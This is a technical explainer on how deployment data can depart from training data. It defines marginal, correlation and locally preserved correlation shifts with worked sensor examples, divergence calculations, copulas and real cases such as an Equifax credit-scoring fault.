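# Marginal, correlation and locally preserved correlation shifts: three ways deployment data can depart from training data

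## Training data, deployment data and what a shift is

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Amos Storkey gives two examples in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In one, a company writes pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and then sells it for use on other cameras. In the other, a consultancy keeps selling intrusion-detection software that it developed from four-year-old data. Storkey observes that textbook methods assume either that the two sets of data match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

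A mismatch between training and deployment data can make no difference or ruin every prediction, depending largely on what changed. A shift may alter individual measurements, so that one now runs higher than it used to. It may also change only how the measurements relate to each other, which is much easier to miss because each measurement still looks normal on its own.

### Features, distributions and dependence

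A feature is a quantity that a model takes as input, such as a patient's age or a temperature sensor's reading. The outcome is the quantity that the model has to predict. A distribution describes which values occur and how often. The *reference distribution*, written p, is the distribution of the data on which developers trained or approved the model. The *deployment distribution*, written q, is the distribution of the data that the model receives in use; some papers call it the query distribution. Engineers cannot observe p or q directly, so they have to infer whether the two differ by comparing a sample of old records with a sample of recent ones.

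An invented machine with five sensors, a, b, s, t and u, illustrates the other terms. Each sensor produces one reading a minute. In the reference data, every sensor's readings follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so about 95% of them fall between −2 and 2. Readings from different hours are independent.

The *marginal distribution* of a feature is the distribution of that feature alone; for sensor a, it is that bell curve. The *joint distribution* covers all the features together, including how they vary with one another, so it also gives the share of minutes in which a and b both read high. A *conditional distribution* is the distribution of one quantity when another has a fixed value, such as that of b's readings in the minutes when a reads 2.

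Marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. For example, two valves that are each open half of the time could always or never be open at the same time, and the record of either valve alone would look the same.

*Correlation* measures how closely two features follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sensors a and b have a correlation of 0.9, so when one reads well above its average, the other nearly always does too. *Dependence* is broader and means any statistical link. For example, a building may use a lot of electricity on both very cold and very hot days. The correlation between temperature and consumption can then be zero, even though temperature predicts consumption well. When features are jointly Gaussian, as they are on the machine, zero correlation does imply independence, and the means, variances and pairwise correlations determine the whole joint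 distribution.

The *total variation distance* measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that an observer could always tell apart from a single record. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time are 0.2 apart. If someone receives a single record, equally likely to come from either distribution, and guesses which one it came from, the best possible guesser is right with probability one half plus half the distance. For one toss of the coins, that is 60%.

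*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one feature, or group of features, reduces uncertainty about another within a single distribution. It is in nats here because it is calculated with natural logarithms. Independent features have a mutual information of zero, and a fair coin toss and an exact copy of it have about 0.69 nats.

The machine's sensor s has a correlation of 0.5 with both a and b. Sensors t and u are independent of each other and of everything else. The outcome equals a + b plus random noise. A model with plenty of reference data will learn to add a and b and ignore the other sensors, including s, which correlates with the outcome but adds no information once a and b are known.

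### Three kinds of shift

The division into three kinds comes from research on finding broken columns in large datasets. In *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023) set out to locate and repair features such as the readings from one malfunctioning sensor among many good ones, or a column garbled by a faulty data pipeline. They restated the division in *Feature Shift Localization Network* (2025).

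A *marginal shift* changes the distribution of at least one feature taken alone. Suppose sensor a loses its calibration and reads one unit too high. A plot of a's readings alone would reveal the problem.

In a *correlation shift*, every marginal distribution stays the same but the joint distribution changes. Suppose a network fault delays readings from a by one hour and readings from b by two. Over a month, each of these columns contains almost the same values as it would without the delay, so its histogram looks normal. But each row now combines values of a, b and s from three different hours, and the correlations between them are gone.

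In a *locally preserved correlation shift*, the features split into two groups, each group keeps its own joint distribution, and the links between the groups change. This happens on the machine if a and b share a data logger and both arrive one hour late. The readings from a and b still agree, and the relationships among s, t and u are unchanged. The delay removes only the link between the pair and s. An engineer who examined either group separately would find nothing wrong, whatever method they used.

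| Kind of shift | Event on the machine | Each sensor alone | a with b | a and b with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | a reads one unit too high | a changes | same correlation | same correlations |
| Correlation | a arrives one hour late, b two hours late | no change | link lost | link lost |
| Locally preserved correlation | a and b both arrive one hour late | no change | same correlation | link lost |

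Barrabés and colleagues created both kinds of correlation shift by shuffling columns of real datasets. Shuffling each chosen column into a different random order destroys all the links among those columns. Shuffling them all into the same order preserves the links among them but destroys their links with the other columns. In their 2023 paper, they do not name this second case separately but describe it as a correlation shift whose correlations survive locally, hence the name "locally preserved correlation shift". It is therefore a special case of a correlation shift.

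Concern about shifts that single-feature checks miss is a little older. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) considers an adversary who takes over one sensor in a military network. The attacker can loop the sensor's readings from a previous day, so that their marginal distribution looks right. But without control of the other sensors, the attacker cannot make the looped readings fit what those sensors are measuring now.

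### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

None of the three kinds mentions the outcome. The more common vocabulary in machine learning does, and it starts from the joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y. As *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, there are two ways of splitting that distribution into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

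*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the distribution of the features, while P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome given the features, stays fixed. *Label shift* is a change in P(Y), the distribution of the outcome, while P(X | Y) stays fixed. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X), so the same features have a different distribution of outcomes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. An example of label shift is an illness that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. The names vary across the literature. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and both "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. According to *Drift Happens*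 (2026), these categories rarely occur in isolation.

Marginal shifts and both kinds of correlation shift are changes in P(X), and any of them is also a covariate shift if P(Y | X) stays fixed. An analyst can't tell from the features alone whether it does. Barrabés and colleagues point out that an analyst may treat the outcome as one more feature, which brings label shift into the three-way division. But this requires recent outcomes, which often arrive late or never in deployment.

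### Recording faults and changes in the world

The cause of a shift matters as well as its kind. In a *recording fault*, the model receives wrong feature values while the outcome still depends on the true ones. In a *change in the world*, the features take new values or new combinations, and the instruments record them correctly.

In the marginal shift on the machine, the readings of sensor a rise by one unit. If the sensor has lost its calibration, every prediction is now one unit too high. If the quantity it measures has really risen, the outcome has risen with it, and the predictions are as accurate as before. The five columns of readings look the same in both cases.

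The contrast is starker for the locally preserved correlation shift. With a slow data logger, the model adds up hour-old readings, so its predictions are unrelated to the present outcome. Suppose instead that the logger works but engineers have removed a mechanical coupling, so the part under s no longer moves with the parts under a and b. The five readings have the same joint distribution as with the slow logger. But the outcome is still a + b plus noise and the model never used s, so its accuracy does not change.

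Changes in the world can make a model's predictions worse. Storkey argues in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that covariate shift causes no trouble when the model has captured the true relation between features and outcome. But a model that is too simple may fit well where the training data lay and badly where the new data lie. A change in the world can also alter the relation itself, which is called concept drift. Recording faults are not always harmful, since a broken sensor does not affect predictions if the model doesn't use its readings.

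*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example of the problem, using a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will fail to renew. Recorded listening may drop because people listen less, and people who listen less cancel more often. It may also drop because a database join fails. An identifier no longer matches, so the pipeline finds no listening events for some users and fills in zeros. Those users are as active as before and no more likely to leave. The records now contain many people with zero activity who still renew, so the relation between recorded features and outcome has changed. This looks like concept drift to an analyst, although the subscribers have not changed.

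A wrong guess about the cause has serious consequences. Leest and colleagues simulated a change in the user population and a change in how data are recorded. For each, they applied two methods for estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, without any new outcomes. Importance weighting gives extra weight to the reference users who resemble the current ones, which makes sense if the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs current records with reference records and carries over the known outcomes, which makes sense if only the recording has changed.

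| Simulated event | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport | Error of assuming no change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Failed join for half of the records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes. For the other cause, or a mixture of the two, an engineer would have done better to assume that the score had not changed.

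In medicine, a developer may train a model on body mass index measured by clinic staff, and a hospital may then use the model where patients report their own height and weight. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives this example and also the "Will Rogers" phenomenon from oncology, in which a more sensitive diagnostic tool moves patients from one disease stage to another although nobody's health has changed. In water networks, sensor failures and changes in consumer demand affect sensor readings at the same time. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) mentions public holidays, large sports events and the weather among the causes of changes in demand.

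With a single sensor, it is sometimes provably impossible to tell the two causes apart from the readings alone. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) treats a reading as the sum of the true value, the sensor's bias and random noise. A sudden jump in the true value and an equal jump in the bias produce the same sum, so the readings have the same distribution under both explanations, and no test on them alone can do better than chance.

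Information from outside the readings can help distinguish a real change from an instrument error. If a pump can raise the level in a tank only at a limited rate, a faster rise must come from the instrument. A second sensor that measures the rate of change helps with slow drifts, because it registers a real trend but not a growing bias in the first sensor. In Klymenko's tests on simulated streams, the method correctly attributed only 2 of 207 detected sensor drifts to the instrument when it had one sensor, but 198 of 213 with the rate sensor added.

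## The three kinds defined exactly

The kind of a shift depends only on the distributions p and q, whatever caused them to differ. Barrabés and colleagues define the three kinds using a distance between distributions, a tolerance, and a division of the features into two sets.

### The conditions

C is the set of altered features, which the paper calls corrupted, and S is the set of unaltered ones. A subscript restricts a distribution to some of the features, so p_S is the joint distribution of the features in S in the reference data, and p_i is the marginal distribution of feature i. D is a distance or divergence, such as the total variation distance, that is zero only for identical distributions. The tolerance ε is the largest value of D at which two distributions still count as the same.

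A *feature shift* occurs when

D(p, q) > ε and D(p_S, q_S) ≤ ε.

The two distributions differ, but deleting the columns in C makes them match.

| Kind | Condition |
|---|---|
| Marginal shift | D(p_i, q_i) > ε for at least one feature i |
| Correlation shift | D(p, q) > ε, but D(p_i, q_i) ≤ ε for every feature i |
| Locally preserved correlation shift | D(p, q) > ε, but D(p_S, q_S) ≤ ε and D(p_C, q_C) ≤ ε |

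Barrabés and colleagues then set ε = 0, so that "at most ε" means "identical". This is the safer choice, because a positive tolerance can put a shift in the wrong class. Suppose 100 of 300 independent sensors each drift upward by 0.2 standard deviations. Each drifting sensor's marginal moves by a total variation distance of only 0.08, but the joint distributions before and after the drift are 0.68 apart. This is a marginal shift under ε = 0, but it would count as a correlation shift under ε = 0.1, even though the sensors are independent before and after.

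### How the kinds nest

With ε = 0, every shift is either a marginal shift or a correlation shift, but not both, because either some marginal differs or none does. A locally preserved correlation shift is always a correlation shift, because preserving the joint distributions of C and S also preserves every marginal. Each feature belongs to one of these groups, and a group's joint distribution determines the marginals of its features.

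With a positive tolerance, this argument works only if D can't grow when an analyst deletes columns. Total variation distance has this property, because any event that involves only the remaining columns is also an event in the full data. The integrated squared difference between two densities can grow. Adding the unrelated sensor t to both datasets multiplies this difference by about 0.28, so a single feature could exceed the tolerance while the full distributions stayed within it.

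The names are a little misleading, because a marginal shift can also change the dependence between features, while a correlation shift changes only the dependence. In one test, Barrabés and colleagues replace every value of a feature with a random number between 0 and 1. This counts as a marginal shift, even though it destroys the feature's links to everything else as well as changing its marginal distribution.

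### When a correlation shift is locally preserved

If only one feature is altered and it keeps its marginal distribution, any resulting shift is locally preserved. C then contains only that feature, so p_C = q_C means its marginal is unchanged, and p_S = q_S because the other features were not altered. Two examples are the looped sensor described by Kulinski and colleagues, and sensor a's readings arriving one hour late while those from the other four sensors arrive on time.

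An alteration may also produce no shift. If sensor t's readings arrive an hour late, nearly every value in its column is wrong, but the joint distribution stays the same because t was already independent of the other sensors. No comparison of p with q could therefore reveal the delay.

Barrabés and colleagues know which features are in C because they altered them. An analyst who has only the two datasets must check whether any split of the features into two groups leaves each group's joint distribution unchanged. The result can differ from what the list of altered features suggests. If the machine had no sensor s, and a arrived one hour late and b two hours late, the altered pair {a, b} would lose its internal link and so would not keep its joint distribution. But no other link would change, so the shift would still be locally preserved, because {a} and {b, t, u} would each keep their joint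 distribution.

For Gaussian data, we can check every split at once with a graph. A correlation shift doesn't change means or variances, so a group of features keeps its joint distribution exactly when the correlations within it stay the same. The graph has a dot for each feature and a line between any two features whose correlation changed. The shift is locally preserved exactly when the dots can be divided into two groups with no line inside either group. A graph that can be divided this way is called *bipartite*.

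When a and b both arrive one hour late, the changed pairs are a–s and b–s. Putting a and b in one group and s in the other leaves no line inside either group, so the shift is locally preserved. When a arrives one hour late and b two hours late, the pair a–b also changes, and the three lines form a triangle. Any division into two groups puts at least two of the three sensors together, and a line joins them, so this shift is not locally preserved.

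The split need not be unique. When a and b are late together, the data show that they are on the opposite side from s. Sensors t and u have no lines, so each can go on either side, which gives four valid splits.

Barrabés and colleagues also simulate a locally preserved shift with 1,000 features, of which 200 are altered. They start from a Gaussian covariance matrix, keep every entry for two features within C or within S, and set every entry that links C with S to zero. For non-Gaussian distributions, an analyst has to compare the full joint distribution of each group, because the joint distribution of three features can change while the joint distribution of every pair stays the same.

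### Copulas: dependence without the marginals

The division into marginal and correlation shifts relies on separating the marginals from the dependence between features. For continuous features, the *copula* makes this separation exact. It is the joint distribution of the features after each reading is replaced by its percentile, the share of that sensor's distribution at or below the reading. For example, a reading at the median becomes 0.5. Each feature's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its original marginal.

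Sklar's theorem says that the marginals and the copula together determine the joint distribution. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep into The Domain Shift*, state it for densities as

p(x_1, …, x_d) = c(u_1, …, u_d) × p_1(x_1) × … × p_d(x_d),

where u_i is the percentile of x_i and c is the density of the copula. The theorem also works in the other direction. As *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) puts it for two features, any copula and any continuous marginals combine into a valid joint distribution. So marginals and dependence can change separately or together, and neither restricts the other.

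A correlation shift changes the copula but none of the marginals. A marginal shift changes at least one marginal and may also change the copula. For example, if sensor a reads one unit too high, the order of its readings does not change, so the copula doesn't either.

*Copula-based Kernel Dependency Measures* (2012) gives the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of a single feature leaves the copula unchanged. Such a transformation can still change the correlation coefficient. For example, if a software update replaces each reading of sensor a with its exponential, the copula stays the same, but the correlation between a and b falls from 0.9 to 0.69 because the relation is no longer linear. A drop in the correlation coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the dependence has changed, and "copula shift" would be a more accurate name than "correlation shift".

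In practice, an analyst does not know the true percentiles and uses sample ranks instead. *The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* (2013) calls this the empirical copula transformation.

Marginal and correlation shifts are harder to separate when features have only a few possible values. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Non-Parametric Copulas* (2013) notes that the copula is unique when the marginals are continuous. For binary features, several copulas can fit the same data, and the marginals limit how strong a correlation can be. Two alarms that are each on half of the time can have a correlation of 1. If one is later on only 10% of the time, this marginal shift forces their correlation down to at most 1/3. The definitions of the three kinds still apply to such data because they compare the distributions directly, without using copulas.

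### How large the shifts are

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is a convenient measure for the size of a shift:

KL(p, q) = the average, over records drawn from p, of ln[p(x) / q(x)].

It is zero when p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also links the shuffling experiments to mutual information.

Shuffling the columns of C as a block keeps p_C and p_S but makes the two groups independent, so q(x) = p_C(x_C) × p_S(x_S). Substituting this into the formula gives

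KL(p, q) = average of ln[p(x) / (p_C(x_C) p_S(x_S))] = I(C; S).

The size of the shift is therefore exactly the mutual information between the two groups.

Shuffling the columns of C separately also destroys the links inside C, so q(x) is now p_S(x_S) times the product of the marginals p_i(x_i) for the features in C. Multiplying and dividing by p_C(x_C) inside the logarithm splits the average into two parts:

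KL(p, q) = I(C; S) + average of ln[p_C(x_C) / product of the p_i(x_i)].

The second part is the *total correlation* of C. It measures how strongly the features in C depend on each other and is never negative. For a pair of features, it is their mutual information.

On the five-sensor machine, a delay has the same effect on the distribution as a shuffle, because readings from different hours are independent. For Gaussian features, the mutual information between {a, b} and s is −½ ln(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance of s that a and b together explain. The correlation is 0.9 between a and b and 0.5 between each of them and s, so R² is 0.5/1.9, or about 0.263. If a and b are both one hour late, the size of the shift equals this mutual information, 0.153 nats. If a is one hour late and b two, the correlation between a and b is lost too, which adds −½ ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.830 nats, for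 a total of 0.983.

| Event on the machine | Kind of shift | KL(p, q) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| t arrives one hour late | none | 0 |
| a and b both arrive one hour late | locally preserved | 0.153 |
| a arrives one hour late | locally preserved | 0.839 |
| a arrives one hour late, b two hours late | correlation, not locally preserved | 0.983 |
| a reads one unit too high | marginal | 2.679 |

Delaying one sensor produces a much larger shift than delaying two together, because when only a is late, its reading doesn't match the current reading of b. When both are late, their readings still match each other, and only their weaker correlation with s is broken.

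Cook (2025), in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, proves a related identity for the case in which the second distribution's features are independent and share one marginal. The divergence is then the sum of the marginal divergences and the total correlation of the first distribution. One of Cook's numerical checks amounts to drawing two balls from an urn with three balls of one colour and two of another. Each draw, taken alone, has a 60% chance of the first colour, whether or not the first ball is put back. Without replacement, the draws depend on each other, and this dependence accounts for all of the divergence between the two procedures, which is about 0.046 bits, or 0.032 nats.

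The parts do not add up to the total when the features of the second distribution depend on each other. When sensor a reads one unit too high, its marginal divergence is 0.5 nats and the copula has not changed, but the total divergence is 2.679 nats. The rest is there because a and b normally agree closely, so a constant gap of one unit between them is much more unusual than a high reading of a alone.

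Knowing the size of a shift is also not enough to identify its kind. Ma and colleagues compare two independent standard Gaussians with two altered versions. One has a mean of 1 for the second feature, and the other has the same marginals as the original but a correlation of about 0.8 between the features. Both have a KL divergence of exactly ½ from the original. Ma and colleagues therefore measure marginal and dependence differences separately when they adapt a model to new data, so that the model can give more weight to dependence where it matters more, as in a market crash, when share prices move together more than usual.

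These numbers also depend on the order of p and q, because the KL divergence is not symmetric. If we average over the deployment records instead, the divergence is 0.204 nats when a and b are late together and 3.55 nats when their delays differ.

### Reversing the sign of a feature

A wiring mistake or a changed convention may reverse the sign of a column. Barrabés and colleagues test a version of this by scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 and then replacing x with 1 − x. Their table lists the result as a change in the marginal, p_i ≠ q_i, but whether the marginal changes depends on the feature.

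A skewed feature whose density falls in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1 has a mean of 1/3. The reversal raises the mean to 2/3, and the total variation distance between the old and new marginals is 0.5, so this is a marginal shift. If the density is symmetric around ½, the reversal leaves the marginal unchanged. The shift is then a correlation shift, as long as the feature's relationships with the others change. It is also locally preserved, because only one feature was altered. Likewise, reversing a yes-or-no column turns a 30% share of yeses into 70% but leaves a 50% share unchanged.

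Sensor a's distribution is symmetric around zero, so reversing its sign leaves its histogram unchanged. But its correlation with b goes from 0.9 to −0.9, and with s from 0.5 to −0.5. The KL divergence is 8.71 nats, more than three times that of the marginal shift in the table above. So a correlation shift isn't necessarily subtle, and the same operation can produce either a marginal or a correlation shift.

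The measure that Ma and colleagues use for dependence, *copula distance*, does not detect sign reversal. It calculates how far each pair of features is from independence in each dataset, then takes the difference. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 are equally far from independence, so the copula distance for a and b is zero even though their correlation has changed sign.

### Other meanings of "correlation shift"

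Other researchers use "correlation shift" for changes that involve the outcome. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, study image classifiers that rely on attributes with no causal role in the label, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. In the Colored MNIST dataset, digits are red or green, and the link between colour and label flips between training and test data. Ye and colleagues measure such a correlation shift as

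½ × the sum over z of √(p(z) q(z)) × the sum over y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|,

where z is the value of the non-causal attribute and y is the label. For continuous attributes, an integral replaces the sum over z. Suppose there are two equally common colours and two labels, and colour matches label in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The measure is then 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

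If colour and label are two columns of a table, this is also a correlation shift in the sense of Barrabés and colleagues, since both marginals stay the same. If the features are pixels, it generally isn't. Suppose a pixel is part of the digit in 60% of images with one label and 20% of images with the other, and red goes with the first label in training. That pixel is then red in 28% of training images and 12% of test images, which is a marginal shift. So how a shift is classified can depend on how the data are represented.

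Ye and colleagues pair correlation shift with *diversity shift*, which covers attribute values that appear in only one of the two datasets. Many marginal shifts are neither kind. For example, if the quantity that sensor a measures really rises by one unit, every value that was possible before is still possible and the relation between features and outcome is the same, so both kinds of shift are zero by their formulas.

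Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, define correlation shift as a shift in which only the distribution of the non-causal attribute given the label may change. The distribution of labels stays fixed, as does the distribution of inputs given both the label and the attribute. The attribute's marginal distribution can change as a result. For example, suppose the label is hair colour and half of the people in a set of photographs are blond. If the share of men rises from 10% to 50% among blond people and stays at 50% among the others, the overall share of men rises from 30% to 50%. This is a correlation shift under Yi and colleagues' definition and a marginal shift under that of Barrabés and colleagues.

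In fairness research, a correlation shift is a change in the link between the label and a protected group. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a difference between two datasets in the correlation coefficient between a binary label and binary group membership. The paper shows that a stronger correlation makes it harder for a model to be accurate while giving both groups the same rate of positive predictions. When the marginals are fixed, the coefficient is proportional to the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels. If both groups are equally large and 70% of one group and 30% of the other repay a loan, the correlation is 0.4. If the rates become 60% and 40%, it falls to 0.2. With only these two columns and fixed marginals, this change is a locally preserved correlation shift.

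But the coefficient also depends on the marginals. If the group with the 70% rate shrinks to a tenth of the population and both repayment rates stay the same, the correlation falls from 0.4 to about 0.25. Roh and colleagues would call this a correlation shift, but it is a marginal shift in the three-way division.

A paper can also describe the same case under another name. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the case where each feature keeps its distribution but the relationships between features change as a hard form of covariate shift.

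### The outcome as one more column

Counting the outcome as another feature, as Barrabés and colleagues allow, can change how a shift is classified. A marginal shift stays marginal, because any marginal that differed before still differs. But a correlation shift among the features can become a marginal shift. For example, if a, b and s become independent of each other, the shift in the readings alone is a correlation shift. The variance of a + b also falls from 3.8 to 2, however, so the outcome varies less than before, and the shift is marginal when the outcome is included.

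Label shift changes the distribution of the outcome, so it is always a marginal shift in the extended table. Concept drift is a locally preserved correlation shift when the relation between features and outcome changes but the joint distribution of the features and the marginal distribution of the outcome stay the same. The features then form one intact group and the outcome forms the other.

One family of methods for adapting models assumes a form of shift that excludes this case. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* studies shifts in which q(x, y) = h(x) g(y) p(x, y) for some functions h and g, which include covariate shift and label shift. Suppose such a shift leaves the distribution of the features and that of the outcome unchanged. The sum KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) is the average of ln h(x) + ln g(y) under q minus its average under p. Each logarithm depends only on the features or only on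 the outcome, so if the averages are finite, the difference is zero and p and q are identical. A method that assumes this form therefore cannot represent a change that affects only the link between features and outcome.

The extra column can also distinguish a recording fault from a change in the world when the readings alone cannot, as with the slow data logger and the removed mechanical coupling. Both events are still locally preserved correlation shifts, but the outcome belongs to a different group in each. When the coupling is removed, the outcome still follows the readings of a and b but loses its link with s, so the groups are {a, b, outcome} and {s, t, u}. When the logger is slow, the outcome follows the true current values and keeps its link with s, so the groups are {a, b} and {s, t, u, outcome}.

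The divergences also differ in size. Removing the coupling still gives a divergence of 0.153 nats, because the outcome adds no information about s once a and b are known. If the noise in the outcome has variance 1, the slow logger gives 0.820 nats, because the delay also breaks the strong link between the recorded readings and the outcome.

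## Marginal shifts: single features change

A marginal shift can move a feature's average, widen or narrow its spread, make its values coarser, or change how often each category occurs. These changes have different causes, and some do far more damage than others.

### Forms and causes

A feature's mean rises when a sensor loses its calibration and reads too high, or when the measured quantity itself rises. The mean of a clinic's age column also rises when the clinic starts admitting older patients.

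A feature's spread can change while its mean stays the same. A loose cable adds random noise, which pushes some readings up and others down by similar amounts. In one test, Barrabés and colleagues add or subtract a small constant at random, which leaves the mean almost unchanged. A sensor stuck on its average reading keeps the same mean but has no spread.

Readings lose precision when, for example, a new database column stores only whole numbers. A new unit or code replaces every value. For example, a body temperature of 37 becomes 98.6 when a thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such mismatches often appear when organisations pool their data. Barrabés and colleagues (2025) mention laboratories with different hardware and processing, and genetic studies that use different genotyping arrays, the chips that read a person's DNA variants.

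In a categorical feature, the frequencies of the categories change because the population is different or because people enter the data wrongly. Barrabés and colleagues simulate such errors by flipping yes-or-no values with a fixed probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. When a category is rare, the false entries outnumber the true ones. If 2% of patients have a disease and a fault flips 20% of the entries, the recorded share rises to 21.2%, and only 7.5% of the patients recorded as ill have the disease.

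On the five-sensor machine, the model adds the readings of a and b, so an error in the recorded value of a changes the prediction by the same amount. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) therefore rises by the average square of the recording error. The table also gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Recording fault in sensor a | Mean of a | Standard deviation of a | Rise in mean squared error |
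|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 2 too high | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reads 2 too high or 2 too low at random | 0 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rounded to whole numbers | 0 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Millimetres instead of centimetres | 0 | 10 | 81 |

Only the offset changes the mean of a. The random noise does exactly as much damage as the offset, and the change of unit does twenty times as much, but both leave the mean at zero.

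The faults also differ in how easily an engineer can repair them. An engineer who learns of an offset or a new unit can recover the true readings by subtracting or dividing. Noise, rounding and a stuck sensor destroy information, so the engineer can only estimate the true values from the other sensors.

### Values outside the training range

The damage depends on the type of model as well as the form of the shift. The rule a + b is linear, so its prediction keeps rising with a. A decision tree instead learns cut-offs that divide each feature's range into intervals, and predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same intervals. It has no cut-offs above the largest training value, so it gives the same prediction for a reading slightly above that value and one far above it. Tree ensembles, such as random forests, combine many trees and have the same property.

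Suppose the reference readings of a ran from −4 to 4. An idealised tree ensemble has learned a + b perfectly within that range and treats any reading above 4 as 4. The table compares how much mean squared error rises for the two models.

| Event | Linear rule | Idealised tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| a reads 2 too high | 4 | 4.0 |
| a reads 100 too high | 10,000 | 17 |
| a really rises by 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
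| a really rises by 6 | 0 | 5.0 |

A real rise leaves the linear rule as accurate as before. The ensemble still predicts well after a rise of 2, because only about 2% of the readings then exceed 4. After a rise of 6, nearly all the readings exceed 4, and the ensemble's predictions are about 2 too low.

When a recording fault is large, the ensemble does better than the linear rule. If a is recorded as 100 too high, every prediction of the linear rule is off by 100, while the ensemble treats all these readings as 4. Its inability to extrapolate, which is a weakness when the actual values change, limits its error when an instrument fails badly.

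The calculation understates the ensemble's error. If a rises and b doesn't, the pairs of readings are unlike almost anything in the training data, and a real ensemble would predict badly for many of them even when both values are within their training ranges. If the outcome stopped rising once a passed 4, however, the linear rule would overshoot and the ensemble would be right.

The way data is prepared can also turn a harmless shift into a harmful one. Some pipelines rescale each new batch of readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the machine, this removes an offset of 2. But it also removes a real rise of 2, so the linear rule's predictions are 2 too low and its mean squared error increases by 4.

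*The impact of updated imaging software* examines machine learning models for breast cancer diagnosis before and after an update to the software that produces their ultrasound images. Some of the models generalised well between the old and new software, while others did so poorly.

### Fixed thresholds and calibration

Many systems turn a score into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a fixed threshold. As *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* points out, developers often choose the threshold in advance from validation data, assuming that these data will stay representative of new patients.

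Suppose an engineer inspects the machine whenever the model's prediction exceeds 3.2, which happens in 5% of minutes in the reference data. That share rises to 27% whether a reads 2 too high or really rises by 2. In the first case about four in five of the alarms are false, while in the second every alarm is justified.

In a linear model, an offset adds the same amount to every patient's score, so the order of the scores stays the same. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of performance, depends only on this order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The offset therefore leaves the AUC unchanged even though false alarms increase, and raising the threshold by the same amount removes the extra false alarms. Random noise changes the order of the scores, and no new threshold can undo that.

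The AUC also doesn't measure *calibration*. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the patients it assigns a 10% risk later have the outcome, and likewise for every other level of risk. Many medical models calculate the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.5 and is recorded as 2 units too high. The log-odds are then too high by 1, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a predicted risk of 23%.

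Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation after deployment. The study found that calibration often drifted before the systems' ability to rank patients detectably changed. The drift was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patient population. Missing inputs can cause a marginal shift because many pipelines fill the gaps with a fixed value. The study is observational, so the missing inputs may have accompanied the drift without causing it.

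### Documented failures

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) describes a case from credit scoring in a consent order against the credit bureau Equifax. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Test code ended up in the live system, and some scoring models began to calculate date-based features from a fixed date instead of the current one. The fault lasted until 8 April. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores that were at least 10 points too low, and for 139,000 of them the error was 25 points or more.

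According to *Equifax Facing Class Action After ‘Glitch’*, Equifax told lenders and resellers that the affected features might include the number of credit inquiries in one month and the age of a person's oldest account. If the fixed date lay three months in the past, a ten-year-old account would appear three months younger, and so would nearly every other account. This is a constant offset, like the one in sensor a.

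Equifax said publicly that most scores did not shift and that the information in people's credit reports had not changed. An engineer who checked those reports would therefore have found nothing wrong. The error arose between the stored data and the model, so it would have shown up in the features the model received.

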